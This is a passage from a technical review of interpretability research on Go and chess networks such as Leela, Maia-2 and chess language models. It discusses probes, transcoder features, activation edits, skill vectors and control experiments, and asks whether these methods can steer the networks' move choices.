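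For ELF OpenGo, a superhuman program, the probes scored 0.86 for *ko* (a repeating capture), 0.73 for *atari* (a threat to capture) and 0.73 for *eye*. These scores are respectable, given that reviewers often don't mention what is obvious. They were almost perfectly correlated (0.97) with the scores for a much weaker network trained to imitate human players. A probe's score therefore seems to depend more on how consistently people use a word than on how well the network plays. Tomlin and colleagues do not claim that either network uses the information.

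Other studies explain a Go network's output without editing its activations. Ling, Ma and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining AlphaGo*, estimated which nearby stones contribute to a new move's effect on ELF OpenGo's evaluation. *Explaining How a Neural Network Play the Go Game* (2023) breaks down KataGo's evaluation into the effects of particular combinations of stones.

The work from 2026 mostly uses KataGo as a tool. *TReC* (2026) compares Go moves by how similar the resulting boards look in three of KataGo's internal representations, and *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go* (2026) uses KataGo's predictions of who will own each point to measure the tension in a position. In *Explaining Chess and Go with Discovered Motifs*, Press and Golubev (2026) have a language model write short programs that detect patterns, without looking inside the engine. They keep the patterns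 that occur more often in winning positions than in losing ones and use them to explain why one move is better than another. They state that their measure of a good explanation doesn't test whether the explanation matches the engine's internal reasoning.

Research on Go and Hex networks lags furthest behind chess research in steering. In chess, Schut and colleagues amplified concept vectors in AlphaZero and measured how well it then solved themed puzzles. None of the Go and Hex studies adds a direction to a network's activations to produce a chosen move, and the only activation edits in them are Du's patches. A first attempt could add the directions from the existing linear probes for *atari* and *eye* to the activations of ELF OpenGo, whose code is public.

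## Can single internal features be edited to change Leela's choice of move?

The look-ahead experiments on Leela replaced all the activations on a square, or cut an attention link and all the information it carried. Lin and colleagues made much smaller edits. They broke the network's computation into features with simple labels, such as "one of my own pawns stands here", and changed one or a few at a time. Some of these edits inserted a false fact about a position, such as a rook defending a square it can't reach, without copying activations from a second board.

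The network was BT4, a newer and wider Leela model than T82, which Sandmann et al. and Jenner et al. studied. BT4 represents each square with 1,024 numbers and has 32 attention heads per layer.

### Replacing layers with features

In each layer of the transformer, a small network called an MLP (multilayer perceptron) follows attention and processes each square separately. Its individual units, called neurons, are hard to label because one neuron often responds to several unrelated things. Three chess players rated how consistently each neuron responded to the same thing, and the average was only 2.05 on a scale from 1 to 5.

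A transcoder is a substitute for the MLP. It takes the same input x and learns to produce the same output, but it has to build the output from a few features:

z = Top-K(W_E x + b_E)

output ≈ W_D z + b_D

The first line scores 16,384 features, keeps the 30 highest for each square and sets the rest to zero. Each column of W_D is the vector one feature contributes to the output. Unlike a sparse autoencoder, a transcoder approximates the MLP's mapping from input to output, so it describes what the MLP computes and not just what the activations contain. The players gave the transcoder's features an average rating of 4.15.

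Attention needs a different substitute. He, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition*, developed one for language models. They argue that one attention head can do several unrelated jobs and that several heads can share one job. About a quarter of the units they found were spread over more than one head, so an experimenter who removes heads one at a time could miss them. Their method replaces a layer's heads with thousands of simpler ones, each of which passes a single number between positions:

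z_i = Σ_j A_ij v_j

In the chess version, A_ij is the attention weight with which square i reads from square j, and v_j is the number it reads there. The total z_i sets the strength of one fixed output vector. Each term of the sum shows how much of a feature's value came from one square. For example, a feature on h7 might get nearly all of its value from a bishop on d3.

The substitutes are imperfect copies that explain more than 60% of the variance in each layer's output, with the worst fit for attention in the middle layers. Lin and colleagues made the edits in the original network and left in place everything the substitutes had missed, so the imperfect fit matters less for the edits than one might expect. But a computation that the substitutes miss can't appear among the features.

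Lin and colleagues labelled features by looking at the squares where each was most active, then checked some of the labels against hand-written rules. The own-pawn feature in the first layer followed its rule perfectly. A feature for squares that an enemy rook defends along its rank followed its rule 99.3% of the time, but was active on only 23.8% of the squares that fitted the rule, so it is narrower than its label. Labels for tactics were less reliable. A layer-13 feature for squares where the queen or rook could give checkmate followed its rule 64.5% of the time.

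### Building a pathway for one move

To edit a feature, Lin and colleagues changed the residual stream h to

h + α a d

where a is the feature's current activation and d is its output vector. Setting α to −1 removes the feature's contribution. Setting it to −2 removes the contribution and then subtracts the same amount again. The rest of the network runs as usual.

They used such removals to build what they call a reasoning pathway for a move:

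1. Remove each active feature in turn and record how much the move's probability changes.
2. Keep the features with the largest effects (200 in the main case study).
3. For each pair of these features, remove the earlier one and record how much the later one changes.
4. Draw a link if the later feature changes by more than 10%.

Up to 57,600 features can be active in one position, because each of the 15 layers has two parts, and each part can have 30 active features for each of the 64 squares. The second step discards more than 99% of them. The resulting map is causal, unlike a probe's output, but it applies only to one move on one board.

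In a check on 100 positions, the probability of the top move changed almost in proportion to α as α varied between −2 and 2, so the effect of a small edit is fairly predictable. But removing features one at a time can miss those with duplicates, because a duplicate can still have the same effect, as happened in the case study.

### A missed mate in one

In the position that Lin and colleagues studied most closely, White can checkmate at once by taking the pawn on h7 with the queen. White's bishop on d3 protects the queen, and Black's rook on f7 can't recapture because Black's own knight on g7 blocks it. Yet Leela gives the mate a probability of only 28.8%, compared with 35.8% for a pawn capture on g7 and 26.1% for a queen capture on d7. Such failures are rare, since BT4 solved 99.6% of 20,000 mate-in-one puzzles.

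| Change | Probability of the mate | Change in log odds |
|---|---|---|
| None | 28.8% | – |
| Cut the bishop's links from d3 to h7 in three attention features | 23.4% | −0.3 |
| Subtract those three features at double strength | 0.7% | −4.0 |
| Copy "an enemy rook defends this square" from g7 to h7 | 9.3% | −1.4 |
| Remove the own-pawn feature on g2 | 90.6% | +3.2 |
| Remove the g2 pawn from the board | 91.7% | +3.3 |

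The rook edit is the best example of inserting a specific fact. The feature is normally active on g7, where the knight stands, but not on h7. Copying it to h7 made the activations resemble those for a board where the rook could recapture, and the mate became much less likely, as expected. Three layer-1 features on h7 also disappeared, including one for a knight that blocks a rook's protection, but two layer-13 features for the queen's attack on h7 fell by only 31.5% and 14.8%. The later layers seem to have recovered much of the information from other sources.

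This edit goes further than the patches in the look-ahead studies, but the inserted fact still only makes a good move less likely. Lin and colleagues don't report what happens when they copy an unrelated feature of the same size to h7, so some of the drop could come from disturbing that square in any way.

### Copies of the same information in several layers

The mate depends entirely on the bishop's protection, and Lin and colleagues found three attention features, in layers 1, 7 and 8, that bring information about the bishop from d3 to h7. Yet cutting the link in all three lowered the mate's probability by only about five percentage points. Taken alone, this weak result could mislead a reader into thinking that Leela hardly uses the bishop.

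Lin and colleagues instead conclude that the network stores similar information in several layers, so removing part of it leaves enough for the later layers to use. In support of this, the features' output vectors point in nearly the same direction, with cosine similarities between 0.82 and 0.97 (1 means identical directions), compared with an average of 0.17 for random pairs. A strong push against that shared direction could cancel every copy at once, including copies in features that nobody has identified, which would explain the drop to 0.7%.

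But subtracting the features' output at double strength leaves the opposite of the original signal in the stream instead of only erasing it, a state that may never occur in ordinary play. The drop in log odds is about 14 times as large as the one from cutting the links, so doubling the strength can't explain it alone. The first edit also cut only what the features read from d3, while the second subtracted their whole output. Tests at normal strength and with a random direction of the same size would help separate redundancy from general damage, but Lin and colleagues report neither.

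The similar vectors are good evidence of redundancy even without the extreme edit. They suggest that experimenters who want to steer the network should look for a direction that several layers share, because the effect of editing a single feature can greatly understate how much the network depends on what that feature represents.

### Removing the pawn on g2

Only the edit to the own-pawn feature on g2 clearly changed Leela's choice of move. The pawn has no direct part in the mate, but removing its feature moved the mate from second place to first, at 90.6%. Removing the pawn itself from the board gave almost the same result. This comparison is a strong check on the feature's label because there is no doubt about what removing a pawn means.

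The same agreement shows why the edit is of limited use for controlling which moves Leela plays. The feature is in the first layer, so removing it is nearly the same as giving the network a different position. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, found that early features in language models mostly detect patterns in the input, while later ones are more likely to drive the output. Few features did both well, and choosing features by their effect on the output made steering two to three times as effective.

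*Interpretability of SAE Features Representing Check in ChessGPT* reports a similar case in ChessGPT, a chess language model that works from written game records. Raising the model's "check" features greatly increases the score of king moves, but almost none of these features respond to a real check if the record lacks the plus sign that marks it. They seem to detect the symbol more than the situation on the board, so raising them may have much the same effect as adding a plus sign to the record. Similarly, removing the g2 feature doesn't give Leela a general preference for mates, and on another board removing it could hide from Leela a pawn that White needs.

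The edit also changed the scores of all three leading moves:

| Move | Logit before | Logit after removing the feature | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Queen takes h7, mate | 2.04 | 3.53 | 90.6% |
| Pawn takes g7 | 2.26 | −0.79 | 1.2% |
| Queen takes d7 | 1.95 | −2.24 | 0.3% |

The mate's probability would have risen to just over 70% if only the two rival moves' logits had changed, and to about 64% if only its own logit had changed. So the edit worked at least as much by lowering the rivals' logits as by raising the mate's.

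Lin and colleagues attribute the result to excessive caution. The g2 pawn protects White's queen on h3. Removing the pawn's feature weakened a "queen exchange" feature on h3 by 37%, which tends to be stronger when the queen is protected (a correlation of 0.52). Without the pawn feature, they argue, the queen looks vulnerable and the network becomes more likely to move it. They also found that a feature for rook threats moved from g2 to g7, which would count against moving the pawn that captures there. They call the original state "strategic complacency".

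The follow-up edits support only a small part of this account and leave most of the effect unexplained. Subtracting the queen-exchange feature at double strength raised the probability of the mate by 3.6 percentage points and that of the capture on d7 by 2.0. Because the three moves started so close together, this may have been just enough to put the mate first, but it is far less than the 62-point gain to be explained. A vulnerable queen should also make both queen moves more attractive, yet removing the pawn feature nearly eliminated the capture on d7. Copying the rook-threat feature to g7 lowered the probability of the pawn capture from 35.8% to 32.6%, whereas removing the pawn feature lowered it to 1.2%.

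### How much do rival moves share?

To change one move without affecting another, an experimenter needs the two moves to depend on different features. Lin and colleagues compared the 100 most influential features for each of Leela's top two moves in many positions. They measured overlap as the number of shared features divided by the total number of distinct features across both lists.

| Positions | Average overlap | Shared features, out of 100 per move |
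|---|---|---|
| All | 7.05% | about 13 |
| Confident (top move leads by more than 80 points) | 1.63% | about 3 |
| Confused (top move leads by less than 20 points) | 8.39% | about 15 |
| Both moves start on the same square | 13.7% | about 24 |
| Random features, for comparison | 0.17% | fewer than 1 |

The features for one move also affect each other much more than they affect features for the rival move. In confident positions, removing an earlier feature changed later features for the same move by 67.1% on average, and features for the rival move by 1.8%. This fits Cruz's finding that damaging one of two lines can leave the other largely intact, and suggests that an experimenter could find many features that matter much more for one move than for the other.

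The 1.63% figure is probably too optimistic, however, and the 8.39% for confused positions is a better guide. If the top move leads by more than 80 percentage points, the second has a probability below 10%. In their case studies, Lin and colleagues focused on moves above 25% because results for less likely moves are noisier. Noise in the second move's list would lower the overlap even if the two moves shared more of their computation. The move would also be hardest to change in confident positions.

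The overlap between the lists also depends on how they rank features, which the paper doesn't specify. As in Cruz's two-line puzzles, a feature that raises one move's score automatically lowers the other's probability. Ranking features only by their support for a move would therefore reduce the overlap. Ranking them by their effects in either direction would increase it, making the low figures more impressive.

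Even when overlap is low, an edit meant for one move can still affect others, because the measure counts features equally, whatever the size of their effects. In the case study, a single pawn feature greatly changed the scores of all three moves.

Edits in the last layers should be easier to confine to one move. Across 1,000 random positions, the influential features were increasingly concentrated on the top move's start and end squares, and by the last layer nearly all of their influence came from those two squares. Moves that share a square, such as the two queen captures from h3, would still be hard to separate. Editing a move's squares just before the output is also close to changing its score directly, so it could make Leela play the move without changing the plan behind it.

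### What one position can show

All the edits with a specific chess meaning come from a single position. Lin and colleagues chose them after inspecting its pathways and did not test edits fixed in advance on new boards. Leela's choice is also unusually easy to change in this position because three moves are within ten percentage points of each other. The results are good evidence that Leela uses some of these features in this position, but they don't meet the standard for steering.

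The paper shows pathways for four more positions, including the knight sacrifice on g6 from the running example. In that position, features for a rook attack are active on h4, and an attention feature in the last layer helps carry the information back to g6. This agrees with what Jenner and colleagues found in a different Leela network with a different method. But the only edits Lin and colleagues report for this position are the removals that produced the pathway. They don't report, for example, adding a different follow-up to see whether Leela changes its first move.

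The parts of a network that matter may also change from one situation to the next. Litman (2026), in *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer*, removed attention heads one at a time from Maia-3, an eight-layer network, at different settings for the player's rating, keeping the positions and weights the same. Between ratings of 700 and 2500, the average depth of the heads that mattered for knight forks increased by 0.88 layers. A pathway found in one Leela position is therefore a weak basis for choosing an edit in another.

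In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) examined 13 transcoders for language models. Features that closely matched a single neuron tended to reappear when a transcoder was retrained. The others varied more between training runs and did not match how the original layer responds to small changes in its input. If this holds for chess, a second transcoder might divide Leela's tactics into different features. This is less of a concern for the own-pawn feature because removing the real pawn confirmed its meaning.

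A larger test would be feasible because BT4 missed about 80 of the 20,000 mate-in-one puzzles. Researchers could choose a rule in advance, such as removing the feature of any pawn that protects the queen, and count how often the mate becomes the top move. They could compare this count with the count from removing other pawn features, and check how many puzzles BT4 solves without the edit but fails with it.

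### Two other attempts to extract features

Poupart (2024) trained a sparse autoencoder on an older, convolutional Leela network in *Contrastive Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Planning of Chess-Playing Agents*, but didn't edit its features to see whether Leela's moves changed. Following Schut and colleagues, Poupart compared good lines of play with worse ones. Each input combined the activations for a starting position with those for a later position on one of the lines. Training encouraged one group of features to capture what the lines had in common and another to capture the differences, but the two groups were only weakly separated. A classifier telling good lines from worse ones had an F1 score (a combined measure of precision and recall) of 0.57 using the second group and 0.54 using the first, where guessing would score about 0.5. Some features seem to represent rook threats and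 the safety of pieces, but Poupart picked these examples by hand. Other features mostly responded to a fixed square, such as a1, or to one particular line of play.

Monroe and colleagues give a fairer sample of the features in Maia-3. Their transcoder has 8,192 features and covers two of the middle layers of an early version of the network. The features are in arbitrary order, and they annotated the first 20 from each layer, marking six of the 40 as not interpretable. The rest include features for an enemy knight pinned by a bishop and for a square from which a knight can give check. Some labels are less tidy, such as "either a rook in the corner or a center pawn movement option". Because the transcoder is cross-layer, a feature in the earlier layer can contribute to the output of both. This might help with the redundancy in Leela, since one feature could represent information that separate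 transcoders would split into near copies. A single edit would then reach both layers. Monroe and colleagues call their analysis preliminary and didn't test any edits, though *Playing Dumb* (2026) uses sparse features to steer the older Maia-2.

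## Can a chess network's playing strength or habits be steered?

Leela and AlphaZero learn from a search for the best move, while the Maia networks learn to predict the moves people played on Lichess, even when a move loses the queen. Monroe and colleagues trained the same architecture in both ways. The network trained on Leela's self-play games, in which the search examined 600 positions per move, reached a rating of 2374 when it played without search. Maia-3, trained on human blitz games, correctly predicts 57.1% of the moves people play.

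A network that imitates both beginners and experts must have some way of switching between weak and strong play, so it is a good candidate for steering. Someone might want to change a network's overall strength, or how often it plays a certain type of move, such as king moves. A more ambitious aim is to make it follow a particular plan, such as the knight sacrifice on g6 and the rook mate on h4. Overall strength has been the easiest of these to control, and there is hardly any evidence about plans.

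### Strength as an input

People usually get a weaker computer opponent by handicapping an engine. *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (2020), which introduced the first Maia networks, found that handicapped engines don't play like people of a given level. In *Maia-2* (2024), Tang, Jiao and colleagues compared three versions of Leela labelled 1500, 2200 and 3200. Each predicted about 40% of the moves of players rated up to 1600, compared with 51.7% for Maia-2, so weakening Leela did not make it play more like them.

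The first Maia was a set of nine networks, each trained on players of a different rating. Maia-2 is a single network that takes both players' ratings as inputs. It sorts ratings into 11 bands, from below 1100 to 2000 and above, and learns a vector for each band. A convolutional encoder first processes the board without using the ratings. Two transformer blocks then combine the encoder's features, and the rating vectors enter through the queries of their attention:

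query = query from the position + W (player's rating vector, opponent's rating vector)

The rating can therefore change how the network combines information about the board, but not what the encoder extracts from it. Tang and colleagues found that changing the player's own rating altered the predicted move in at most 22% of positions, so most predictions are the same for a beginner as for an expert. Changing the opponent's rating altered the predicted move in at most 6% of positions.

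Maia-3 handles ratings more simply. It learns one vector for a rating of 0 and another for a rating of 5000, and blends them for the ratings in between. For a rating k, the blend is

e(k) = e_weak + (k/5000)(e_strong − e_weak)

Maia-3's rating input has the same form as steering, z + αv, where v is the difference between the two vectors and α is k/5000 for a player rated k. A player rated 1500 therefore gets a strength of 0.3. But Maia-3 learned this direction together with the rest of its weights, so the later layers have adapted to it. Leela has no rating input, so anyone who wants to steer it has to find a direction after training.

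### What changes when Maia-2 plays worse

When Maia-2 imitates a weak player, it might fail to represent a threat, or it might represent the threat and choose a bad move anyway. Jiao, Eilender and colleagues tested these explanations in *Playing Dumb*. They collected 1.15 million positions in which Maia-2 blunders at the lowest rating but plays the best move at and above some higher rating. A blunder here is a move that lowers the estimated chance of winning by more than 10 percentage points.

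They then trained probes for 172 concepts. Most of these concern a specific square, such as whether the opponent has a piece on e5 with more attackers than defenders. Others include forks, pins and danger to the king. The probes averaged about 96% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing, and accuracy for a typical concept varied by only about half a percentage point between ratings. A probe trained on activations at the highest rating was still about 93% accurate at the lowest. Maia-2 therefore represents these concepts in nearly the same way whatever the rating of the player it imitates.

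This result is less surprising than it sounds, because the encoder can't respond to the rating and the residual stream carries the encoder's output through both blocks. Information about an attacked piece would remain readable at every rating unless a block removed it. All 172 concepts can also be computed from the current position without look-ahead.

Tang and colleagues found a different pattern for Stockfish's overall evaluation of a position, which is closer to a judgement than to a fact about the board. They trained probes on Maia-2 just before and just after the attention blocks. After the blocks, the evaluation was easier to read at high ratings than at low ones, while facts such as whether the player had two bishops or could capture the queen were equally readable at all ratings. Maia-2 seems to keep these facts when it imitates a weak player, but some of its assessment of the position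 becomes less accessible. Rating may therefore affect more than how the model uses its knowledge.

### Amplifying concepts

If the low-rated network represents a threat but doesn't respond to it, strengthening the representation might help it respond. Jiao and colleagues trained a sparse autoencoder with 16,384 features on the output of the MLP in Maia-2's second block. To choose features for a concept, they scored each one at a middle rating by how well its activation separated positions with the concept from positions without it, and kept the 100 best.

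They then multiplied the activations of the best features and put the result back into the network, trying 1, 2, 5, 10 or 20 features and multipliers of 2, 5, 10 or 20. For each concept and nearly every rating, they chose the combination that produced the most best moves on the training positions, then tested it on new ones. The control ran the same search over 20 combinations with random features.

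The second intervention retrained the output layer instead of changing the activations. This layer is the linear map from Maia-2's final 1,024 numbers to the move scores, and it contains about 1.9 million parameters, or 8.2% of the network's total. The researchers trained a separate copy for each concept to choose the best move at every rating.

Both interventions covered the 71 concepts with enough suitable positions. In each position, the concept was present, the best move addressed it, and the lowest-rated prediction was a blunder that did not address it.

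| | No change | Random features | Concept features | Retrained output layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best move, rating below 1200 | 14.4% | 16.3% | 42.7% | 82.8% |
| Best move, rating 1400–1599 | 62.1% | 62.9% | 69.8% | 87.0% |
| Best move, rating 1800–1999 | 89.4% | 89.4% | 90.7% | 91.2% |
| Blunders | 52.5% | 47.3% | 32.1% | 8.0% |
| Moves that ignore the concept | 93.7% | 83.8% | 48.6% | 4.1% |

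The last two rows cover only the ratings at which unmodified Maia-2 gets the position wrong. (The first figure in the table isn't zero because the lowest band combines two rating settings, and Maia-2 already finds some of the moves at the second.)

In the lowest band, steering with concept features closed 38% of the gap to players rated 1800–1999. Steering with random features closed less than 3%, so the improvement depends on which features the researchers amplified. The edit also worked on new positions. The average accuracy of the original probes changed by less than one percentage point, so the edit did not noticeably damage the other information in the network.

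But the right move in every test position deals with the concept, so the test doesn't show what the edit does when it is inappropriate. If the concept is an undefended piece on e5, the right move in the test takes it. In an ordinary game, the piece might be bait, and a network with amplified features might take it and lose. To use this method there, someone would have to know which concept matters in each position, which is a large part of knowing what to play.

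The edit also comes very late in the network. After the second block, Maia-2 only averages and normalises its vectors before the linear output layer. Amplifying a feature therefore probably raises the scores of roughly the same moves each time, such as captures on e5. If so, it controls a type of move, which improves play when the position calls for one.

### Why a retrained output layer fails elsewhere

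Retraining the output layer closed 91% of the gap. It worked nearly as well when Jiao and colleagues trained only on activations from the highest rating, with accuracy in the lowest band still rising to 80.0%. They argue that a linear layer can only reweight what the network already represents, so the information needed for the better moves must have been available at low ratings.

That seems right, but the retraining also added information that was not in the activations. The training positions for each concept all call for the same kind of response, so an output layer trained on undefended pieces on e5 can do well by learning to prefer captures on e5. Its training doesn't discourage this preference when another move is better. The information about when to look for a capture comes from the selection of positions, not from Maia-2.

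Jiao and colleagues tested each layer on positions selected for other concepts, and on average it did worse than the original output layer in every band except the lowest. They take this as evidence that the layers recover knowledge of particular concepts and haven't become better players in general. But we would expect the same result from a layer that has learned to overuse one kind of move. Training a single output layer on all the concepts together, along with positions where the tempting response is a mistake, would help distinguish between these explanations.

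The gap between 42.7% for steering and 82.8% for retraining therefore partly reflects the size of the intervention. Steering used at most 20 features and one multiplier, while retraining could adjust 1.9 million weights to produce the right answers. A retrained output layer is essentially a probe for the best move, connected to the output. Its success shows that a decision can be read from the activations. The lower figure for steering shows that amplifying the relevant concepts is often not enough to produce that decision, as nearly half the moves still did not reflect the concept.

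Choosing features differently might narrow the gap. Jiao and colleagues chose theirs by how well they detect a concept, but Arad and colleagues steered language models more effectively with features chosen for their effect on the output.

These results show that a network can play weakly even when it contains information that would support better moves. They don't offer a practical way to make Maia-2 stronger, since by construction it solves every one of these positions when its rating is set to 2000. Jiao and colleagues warn that the results don't locate the mechanism that lowers Maia-2's strength. The ratings act on attention in both blocks, and the original output layer is the same for every rating.

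### A skill vector in a chess language model

An earlier experiment controlled playing strength in a network that had no rating input. Karvonen (2024), in *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, trained two language models, one with 8 layers and one with 16, on 16 million Lichess games. The models read the written record of a game one character at a time and predict the next character. Their input did not include the rules, the board or the players' ratings.

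Knowing how good the players are helps a model predict their next move. A probe on the larger model could tell players rated below 1550 from those above 2050 with 90.5% accuracy, compared with 69.3% for a probe on a model with random weights. Karvonen then calculated a skill vector by subtracting the average activations from 2,000 games by weak players from the average for 2,000 games by strong players. Adding this vector should make the model predict stronger moves, and subtracting it should lead to weaker ones.

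Each version played 5,000 games against Stockfish's lowest level, rated about 1300. Half of the tests began from the normal starting position, and the other half after 20 random moves. A draw counts as half a win.

| Model and start | No change | Vector added | Vector subtracted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 layers, normal | 69.6% | 72.3% | 11.9% |
| 8 layers, normal | 49.6% | 54.8% | 5.5% |
| 16 layers, random | 16.7% | 43.2% | 5.9% |
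| 8 layers, random | 15.7% | 31.3% | 3.6% |

The vector had an uneven effect on the larger model's strength, as estimated from its scores with the Elo formula. From the normal start, adding the vector raised the model's strength by only about 23 points, while subtracting it lowered it by about 490. After random moves, adding the vector raised it by about 230.

A plausible explanation for the large gain is that twenty random moves look like the work of very weak players, so the model predicts the bad moves such players would make. The vector then shifts its estimate of the players' skill. The skill probe supports this, having classified 99.4% of such games as low-skill. Karvonen notes in the blog post *Manipulating Chess-GPT’s World Model* that the vector recovers only about half of the lost performance. A better edit might recover the rest, or the models might just play unfamiliar positions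 badly.

On the normal board, steering has less lost skill to recover. The average rating in the training games was 1690, which is above the models' own strength, so the models were presumably already playing about as well as they could. Karvonen reports the best result from several combinations of layers and intervention strengths, which may slightly inflate the larger model's 2.7-point gain but can't explain a rise from 16.7% to 43.2%.

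The drops are harder to interpret because they could come from general damage to the model, which can make its moves worse while leaving them legal. Karvonen found that the weakened models still made legal moves more than 98% of the time, but the paper doesn't compare the skill vector with a random vector of the same size. Measuring how well the weakened model predicts the moves of low-rated players, as the Maia studies do, would better test whether it plays like a weak person.

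Karvonen also built a skill vector from the probe's weights. After random moves, this vector worked almost as well as the difference of averages in the larger model, with a score of 42.2%. In the smaller model, the score was only 24.7%, compared with 31.3% for the difference of averages. The direction that best separates strong players from weak ones is evidently not always the best one to add.

### Habits of individual players

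*Generative Modeling of Individual Behavior at Scale* (2025) represents each player with a style vector that conditions a move-predicting network. To change one habit, such as how much danger a player's king gets into, the method averages the style vectors of players who share the habit and subtracts the average for the whole population. Adding the difference to any player's vector should shift that habit while limiting changes to other habits. The network learned to respond to style vectors during training, as Maia did with rating vectors, so this is easier than adding a new direction to a finished network.

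A written description can serve the same purpose. *CHSM8* (2026) presents a chess transformer that takes a prompt describing a playing style, such as an instruction to play like a named player. The prompted model matched 54.6% of the named players' moves, compared with 55.5% for copies of a base model that were each fine-tuned on one player's games. According to the paper, most of those copies failed because individual players have too few games online, so prompting came close to a weak alternative. Both figures are also averages over many ordinary moves, which makes them weak evidence of whether a model reproduces a player's distinctive habits.

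### Changing what the network represents on the board

Karvonen also edited the model's internal representation of the position. A language model that reads only the record of a game has to infer where the pieces are, and linear probes on the larger model could identify the contents of a square with 99.6% accuracy. Karvonen found the piece that the model was about to move and subtracted the probe's vector for that piece on its square from the activations, leaving the game record unchanged. If the edit works, the model should behave as if the piece had disappeared.

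The edit raised the share of the larger model's moves that were legal on the board without the piece from 40.5% to 92.0%. Most of the illegal moves without the edit were moves of the missing piece. The edit also made the other pieces less distinct in the probe's readings, so it affected more than its target. When Karvonen searched for a suitable edit strength separately for each move, about 98% of the moves could be made legal.

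Davis and Sukthankar (2025), in *Scaling Effects on Latent Representation Edits in GPT Models (Student Abstract)*, studied this dependence on strength in a 12-layer model of their own. They removed pieces in 500 games and measured how much probability the model then gave to moves that were legal on the altered board. They defined the strength η relative to the size of the activations. For move x, the best value was close to

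H(x) = 0.3 + 0.7e^(−x)

This falls from 1 at x = 0 to 0.56 at x = 1 and 0.33 at x = 3, then stays near 0.3. With a suitable strength, about 92% of the probability went to legal moves, except on the first move. The range of strengths that worked narrowed as the game went on. Davis and Sukthankar suggest that later activations contain finer distinctions, which a large edit overwrites. A strength that works in the opening may therefore be too large in the middlegame.

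The follow-up study by Davis, Vasquez Ferrer and Sukthankar (2026), *Exploring the Limits of Probes for Latent Representation Edits in GPT Models*, adds a random-vector control that Karvonen's lacks. It covers nearly 500,000 edits at a fixed strength of 0.5. Random vectors of the same size as the probe's left the model's first choice unchanged 98.75% of the time, while the probe's vectors left it unchanged 0.05% of the time. After the probe edits, an average of 88.8% of the probability went to moves that were legal on the altered board. This is strong evidence that the edit's direction matters, not just its size.

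Edits based on a sparse autoencoder did barely better than no edit, at about 41%. Davis and colleagues think the autoencoder learned features that help it reconstruct activations but don't correspond to individual pieces. It averaged only about 14 active features per vector, too few for each piece in a typical position to have its own. This result may still be consistent with the partial success on Maia-2, because deleting one piece requires more precision than strengthening a general response to a threat.

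The study also supports testing edits at several layers, not just the one where a probe is most accurate. The probes were most accurate at identifying the board state at layers 7 and 8, but edits worked best between layers 3 and 7. By the later layers, the model has probably already used the board state to choose its move.

### Suppressing a type of move

In an informal experiment on another small chess transformer, which has a vector for each piece, the experimenter made king moves less likely by shrinking the king's vector just before the layer that produces the move probabilities. In positions where king moves had a probability above 10%, dividing the vector by 10 usually reduced that probability to below 1%. Dividing by 100 reduced it further, but setting the vector to zero made little additional difference.

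The edit inevitably failed when the king was in check and had to move, or was the only piece left, because the legal moves must share all of the probability. The probability of castling also often stayed above 20% or 30%, probably because castling moves the rook too, and the experimenter hadn't changed the rook's vector. The castling result is good evidence that each piece's vector supports moves by that piece.

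It is less clear that the edit reveals much about how the network chooses a king move. Like the edit to Maia-2's features, it comes just before the output, where shrinking a vector is close to lowering the scores of certain moves directly. *Fork around and find out part 3 interpreting the knight* describes another part of a network that is specific to one piece, an attention head whose removal affects only knight moves. The king edit can stop the king from moving, but it can't select a good square for the king to move to.

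### Why a plan is harder to control

A skill vector can improve many moves without specifying any of them, because the network still chooses the moves. A plan, however, has to specify at least a first move and what should follow it. Jiao and colleagues did not try to steer plans. Their concepts have fixed labels that depend only on the current board, and they say that extending the work to multi-move plans would require new ways of measuring them.

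Editing the model's representation of the board comes closer, because it can change which plan makes sense. In one example, Davis and colleagues started from an opening in which White's pawn on e4 can capture a black pawn on d5. They edited the activations to put that black pawn back on d7 and move another from e7 to e5, which blocks White's pawn. Before the edit, the model gave the capture a probability of 75.8%. Afterward, it gave 76% to moving the pawn on d2, a sensible choice in the new position. The edit added pieces as well as removing them, without copying activations from another game.

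The problem is that the new move suits a position that isn't on the board. In the running example, an edit that hid a black piece guarding h4 might lead a network to sacrifice its knight, but Black could still stop the mate. Karvonen found a milder version of the problem in the larger model, where 14.6% of moves after the edits were illegal on the real board, often because they put a piece on the square of the one the model no longer represented.

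## How can an intervention mislead about what a representation does?

If editing a network's activations changes its output, that does not by itself show that the network uses the concept the edit is named after. Two chess investigations from 2026, one about pins and one about knight forks, first produced results that seemed to show such use, but further controls weakened that conclusion.

### A pin direction and its placebo

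A piece is pinned when it stands between an enemy rook, bishop or queen and a more valuable piece behind it. If the piece behind is the king, the pin is absolute, and the pinned piece can't legally leave the line. A pinned piece often can't recapture, so the squares it seems to defend may be undefended.

*Linear Pin Representations and the Limits of Patching Evidence* looked for absolute pins in a chess transformer with 270 million parameters that plays without search. The network sorts its estimate of the value of a position or move into one of a series of buckets. It chooses a move by scoring the legal moves and taking the best.

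A linear probe detected pins far better than control probes trained on the raw board, on an untrained network or with random labels. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) shows how much a comparison with simple input features can matter, using a network trained on Othello, a game in which discs can change colour after they are placed. A probe on the network's activations for whether each square was black, white or empty reached 74.5%, no better than the 76.8% from a probe given only the squares where players had placed discs. When the labels were "mine" and "theirs", the activations gave 98.6% and the simple features 80.8%. Only the second comparison shows that the network tracked the colour changes.

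The pin study passed this test. It then computed the difference between the mean activations for positions with and without a pin, and edited the activations along that direction. The value output changed considerably. On this evidence alone, information about pins would seem to be both readable from the activations and causally used by the network.

The study then repeated the edit with a placebo, a direction for the broader concept of a king being aligned with an enemy rook, bishop or queen, whether or not there is a pin. At the same size, the placebo edit changed the value output more than the pin edit did. The two directions were nearly at right angles, so the placebo's effect can't be due to a large overlap with the pin direction.

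The placebo shows that a large change in value isn't specific to pins, but it doesn't show that the network ignores them. The network may well use both pins and alignment with the king. Unlike a medical placebo, alignment isn't inert, because a piece that moves off the line may expose the king to check. A better test would look for an effect that only a pin should have. If a knight is the only defender of a square, writing in a pin on the knight should make captures on that square more attractive, while writing in alignment alone should not.

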